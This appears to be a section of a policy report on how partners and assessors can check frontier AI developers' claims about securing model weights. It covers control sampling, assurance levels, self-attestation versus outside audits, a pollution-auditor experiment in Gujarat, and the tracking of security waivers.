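An assessor often cannot test every control. Suppose a developer claims to meet all 110 controls in a standard, 11 of the claims are false, and an assessor tests 10 controls chosen at random. The chance that all 10 tested claims are true is 99/110 × 98/109 × … × 90/101, or about 33%, so the assessor has a 67% chance of testing at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance of testing it is 10/110, or about 9%.

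| Controls tested | Chance of finding a false claim if 11 are false | If one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 9% |
| 25 | 95% | 23% |
| 55 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

These figures assume that a test always exposes a false claim. If it does so only half the time, as a quick document review might, the 67% falls to about 41%.

A small random sample is therefore a reasonable way to detect a developer that is careless about many controls, but a poor way to detect one that has lied about a single control. That control might be the one that prevents theft of the weights, and the developer might gain by lying about it. In the earlier example, where admitting a gap cost $10 million and a discovered lie cost $100 million, a 9% chance of discovery would give lying an expected cost of $9 million, slightly less than the cost of admitting the gap.

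Assessors should therefore test the most important controls every time. With the same ten tests, an assessor could always check the five controls that matter most for protecting the weights and choose the other five at random from the remaining 105. The assessor would then always test a false claim about one of the critical five, but the chance of testing a false claim about any other control would fall from 9% to 5%. This seems worthwhile, provided that the assessor keeps the random part and does not announce it in advance, since the developer would otherwise know which claims nobody will check.

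The assessor should choose the critical controls based on the possible routes to the weights. For example, a chip's memory protection and the limit on outgoing data may lie on the same route, so it makes sense to test them together. If any test exposes a false claim, the assessor should test more controls, because one false claim in ten is a sign that there are others.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

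The assessor's access limits what even a well-chosen test can show. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. RAND's security levels describe the kind of attacker a developer can stop, so an audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's security is poor.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they do | What they can still miss |
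|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Test for dangerous capabilities, read documents, interview key staff | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, security documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's own tests, compare decisions with policy | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
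| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety and security | Monitor automatically, review major decisions and safety exceptions as they happen | Collusion, tampered monitoring, compromised chip supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, and facilities at short notice | Use several independent teams and hardware attestation, take sample chips apart | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

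For the login control, an AAL-1 auditor might accept a signed statement that every account has a second factor. An AAL-2 auditor would want direct evidence and could find the 40 accounts if the sample included the login system. At AAL-3, monitoring could raise an alarm when someone created a new account without a second factor. An AAL-4 auditor would also consider whether the developer had tampered with the alarm.

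Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work among the first audits at that level. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users and rarely had more than a few weeks. They mostly tested what models could do, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety and security culture. Conventional security audits are much more mature, and some leading developers commission them, but methods for checking the protection of model weights are far less developed.

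The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it projected that AAL-2 would become possible by the middle of the year. It estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Besides completeness, it identifies two obstacles to the higher levels: auditors need to see information that is dangerous to share, and a conclusion can become outdated almost immediately when the company changes its systems.

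Under the Joint Commitment, a partner might hear only that an auditor has finished. It should therefore ask what access the auditor had, when, and which systems the audit covered. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well while leaving the systems that store its weights exposed. An accurate, favourable audit of the public service could then mislead a partner worried about theft.

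### Which security levels could rest on self-attestation

The limits of each kind of evidence suggest a division between claims that a developer can make alone and claims that need an outside check. The division below is an inference from those limits, not a published scheme:

| Claimed level | Who should check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The developer, with configuration data that a partner can request | Most controls are ordinary and easy to observe |
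| SL2 | The developer, with an outside assessor testing a sample every year | A false claim is still fairly easy to find, and the possibility of a test discourages lying |
| SL3 | An outside assessor with AAL-2 access, plus a penetration test | The attacker may be an employee, so the developer's own staff should not be the only judges |
| SL4 | Outside assessors with AAL-3 access and help from government specialists | Few private testers know how state attackers work |
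| SL5 | Several independent teams with AAL-4 access | The attacker may have compromised the chips or the monitoring |

Outside checks are needed at the higher levels partly because a developer may be dishonest, and partly because it may not know how secure it is. A developer usually knows whether its accounts require a second factor, but it may have no idea whether a team of 1,000 state operatives could get in. In that case, even a sincere statement that they could not would be weak evidence. The audits needed for SL4 and SL5 are not yet available, so a developer working towards those levels should for now report which controls it has built and what testers found, without claiming the level itself.

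Whether an assessor checks a control should depend on more than its level. A self-attested SL2 control may be the only thing keeping an employee from accessing the weights of a very dangerous model, in which case an assessor should check it every time. Outside checks can also be cheap for some advanced controls, such as mantraps.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

An outside assessment may still be inaccurate if the developer chooses and pays the assessor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably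 not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants for two years, about half of them chosen at random to use a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
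- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

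Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. But the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit but often did so on those more than ten times over it. Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

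Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's 2025 national audit rules also provide for random assignment, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports.

The result is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it applies only partly to frontier AI. Duflo and colleagues tested the four features together, so they could not determine how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Each feature would also be difficult to apply to AI developers, for different reasons.

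Central payment would be the easiest to copy. Developers could pay into a fund run by a standards body, which would pay the assessors. But assessors would still depend on a few clients. Independence rules in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as too much to earn from one client. An assessor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would earn about 17% of its fees from each.

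Random assignment would be harder. Dozens of audit firms worked in the Gujarat study, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. If only three firms can assess weight security, a developer will often be assigned the same one again, which gives the firm a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year in complex settings. An assignment of two or three years, chosen at random from the qualified firms without conflicts, might be a reasonable compromise.

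Repeat checks would work best for configuration data. Two assessors who query the same login system should get the same list of accounts, just as two engineers who measure the same wastewater should get similar numbers. Two penetration testers, however, may find different routes into a system even if both are careful. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For example, a standards body could ask a developer to create a harmless account without two-factor authentication, then see whether the assessor finds it.

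A voluntary body would have the most trouble copying the penalties, because Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off. If nobody acts on an accurate security audit, the developer may stop denying its gaps without fixing them.

### Checking waivers and plans over time

A waiver or plan that was reasonable in March can become an excuse by December, so somebody has to keep checking it. Suppose that the developer had not finished in August, and that its list of gaps in December 2026 contained these entries:

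| Gap | First closing date | Current date | Extensions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-only accounts | 15 August 2026 | 31 March 2027 | 2 | 12 accounts left at both extensions |
| Staff vetting, under a waiver | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 0 | None recorded |
| AI chips with protected memory | March 2029 | March 2029 | 0 | The chip maker has agreed to build the feature |

The vetting waiver has expired, so the developer is now leaving a control unmet without permission. The list should show that automatically on 1 July, without waiting for anyone to reopen the decision. The login plan has in effect become a waiver, because the developer keeps postponing the date without moving the accounts. The chip plan will last much longer than either, but it is on schedule, so a partner has no reason to treat it as a failure.

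A reader could not tell from the current dates alone that a deadline had been extended, so the list of gaps should keep the first date, the number of extensions and the reason for each. It should also identify gaps by the system they affect, so that a developer cannot close an item and reopen it under a new name. One possible rule would let the developer grant the first extension itself but require an assessor or the standards body to approve a second. Without approval, the developer would lose its conditional status. Supplier delays might deserve more patience if the developer can show the supplier's revised date.

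Partners can also check whether a date is plausible before it passes. In the two months to 1 May, the developer in the original plan moved six of its 40 accounts. At that pace, the other 34 would take until the following April, so a partner had good reason to ask how the developer would speed up the work.

Closing an item also requires evidence, because a task marked complete in the developer's project software is still only self-attestation. For the login gap, an assessor should run the account query again, try to log in with a known password and no second factor, and confirm that cluster B is switched off. Repeating the query a few months later would show whether somebody had restored an old account.

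Employees may know about problems that none of these records show. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest assurance level, rewards for reporting unaccounted-for computing power or theft of the company's assets. Reports of security gaps should go to the assessor or the standards body, since the developer's security chief may have signed the waiver that an employee wants to question. Reports can be mistaken or malicious, but an assessor can often check them quickly against configuration data.

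After an incident, the assessor should compare the intruder's route with the developer's list of gaps. If the list included that route, the disclosure was accurate but the interim protection failed. If the developer knew about the gap and left it out, its attestation was false. If nobody knew about the gap, the search for gaps was inadequate and should be repeated on similar systems. In each case, the developer should correct any earlier statements that the incident disproved and tell the partners that relied on them.

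### Cost, secrecy and the risk to assessors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's stricter duties. That is hardly prohibitive, though it could be for a start-up. The shortage of qualified auditors is probably the more serious constraint, and another reason to let developers attest to ordinary controls themselves. Liability could make the shortage worse, since a small audit firm might refuse to assess the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit far larger than its fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

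Secrecy is a better reason to limit how assessors work than to keep them out. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers. An assessor can work in the developer's building on a monitored computer and take away only the conclusions. Newer methods might reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a developer prove a specific statement about private data without showing it, but such proofs are not yet efficient enough to use at this scale. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the assessor should report that and assume the worst about what it couldn't see. Auditors in other fields already qualify their conclusions in such cases.

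Assessors could themselves become targets, and this objection is harder to answer. A firm that assesses five developers could hold a list of weaknesses in all of them, which might be more useful to a state than access to any one developer. Assessors should therefore leave the evidence on the developer's systems and keep only hashes of it. They should also protect whatever they keep at least as well as the developer does, and tell the developer which controls they themselves don't meet.

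Another precaution is to divide the work so that no assessor sees everything. But a team that examines only the chips and a team that examines only the outgoing data might each report a minor gap without realising that an attacker could combine the two to reach the weights. At least one vetted person has to see both findings, and that person's laptop then needs as much protection as the systems being assessed.
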